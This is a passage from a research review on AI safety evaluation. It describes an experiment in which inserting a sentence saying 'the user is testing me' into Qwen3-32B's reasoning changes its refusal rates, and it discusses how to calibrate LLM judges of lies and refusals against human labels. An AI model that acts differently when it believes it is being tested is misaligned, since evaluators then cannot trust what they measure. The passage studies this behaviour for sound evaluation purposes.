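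Zhuang and Aranguri ran a similar experiment on a model's reasoning. For each of 52 harmful requests, they took a run in which Qwen3-32B had not mentioned a test and replaced one sentence of its reasoning. The new sentence said that the user was testing either the model's capabilities or its safety. They let the model continue 50 times from each version. In their main comparison, refusals were 21.9 percentage points more common when the sentence said the user was testing the model's ability to refuse than when it said the user was testing its ability to follow complex instructions.

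The request and the reasoning before the inserted sentence were the same in both versions, so that sentence must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than the correlation between stated awareness and refusal. But an inserted sentence may affect a model differently from a thought it produced itself, and the experiment cannot show how the model behaves when it is aware but says nothing.

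### Judges calibrated on human labels

Most of these studies use a language model to judge whether an answer is a lie, a refusal or a sign of awareness. Judges make mistakes, which the tests that use them may share. In Desai and colleagues' data, two benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if both used a language model as judge. In the regression that separated judged benchmarks from all others, the coefficient was 0.53 for a shared format and −0.06 for a shared concept. Part of the similarity may come from the free-form answers that judges usually grade, rather than from the judges' errors.

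As one check, Wang and colleagues replaced AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate from a different judge, Gemini. The two measures correlated at 0.69, and the adjusted correlation with jailbreak resistance fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. This makes it less likely that one judge's quirks produced the result, though the two judges may share a bias.

A better check is to have people label some of the answers. Zhuang and Aranguri labelled 40 runs without seeing the judge's decisions, and agreed with the judge about awareness in 90% of them. For MASK, people labelled 150 examples, and the automatic results matched their labels in 86.4% of cases. Agreement alone does not determine the error in a model's measured lie rate, because missed lies and answers wrongly marked as lies can partly cancel out.

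*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to correct the judge's results and calculate confidence intervals. The usual correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, is matrix adjustment for two categories:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge detects 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers. If a model lies 20% of the time, the judge flags 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26% of its answers. Correcting for the judge's error rates gives (26% − 10%)/(90% − 10%) = 20%.

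*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reviews this correction alongside prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, prediction-powered inference adds the average difference between human and judge labels to the judge's overall rate. In the example, the judge's labels average 6 percentage points above the human ones, so the estimate is again 26% − 6% = 20%. With 10,000 answers labelled by the judge and another 500 labelled by both the judge and people, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 using the 500 human labels alone.

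Both corrections can fail if researchers reuse one calibration for several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that this can amplify bias or reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model lies 22% of the time, but so subtly that the judge detects only 70% of its lies. The judge flags 23.2% of its answers, and a correction based on the first model's figures lowers this to 16.5%, which makes the second model look more honest than the first although it lies more often.

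Calibrating the judge for each model avoids this but needs many more human labels. MASK's 150 labelled examples, spread evenly over 30 models, would give only five per model. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) calibrates a judge for different groups of cases, and warns that the method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. Calibration is also limited by the human labels. If labellers prefer longer answers, a judge calibrated to match them will score longer answers higher too.
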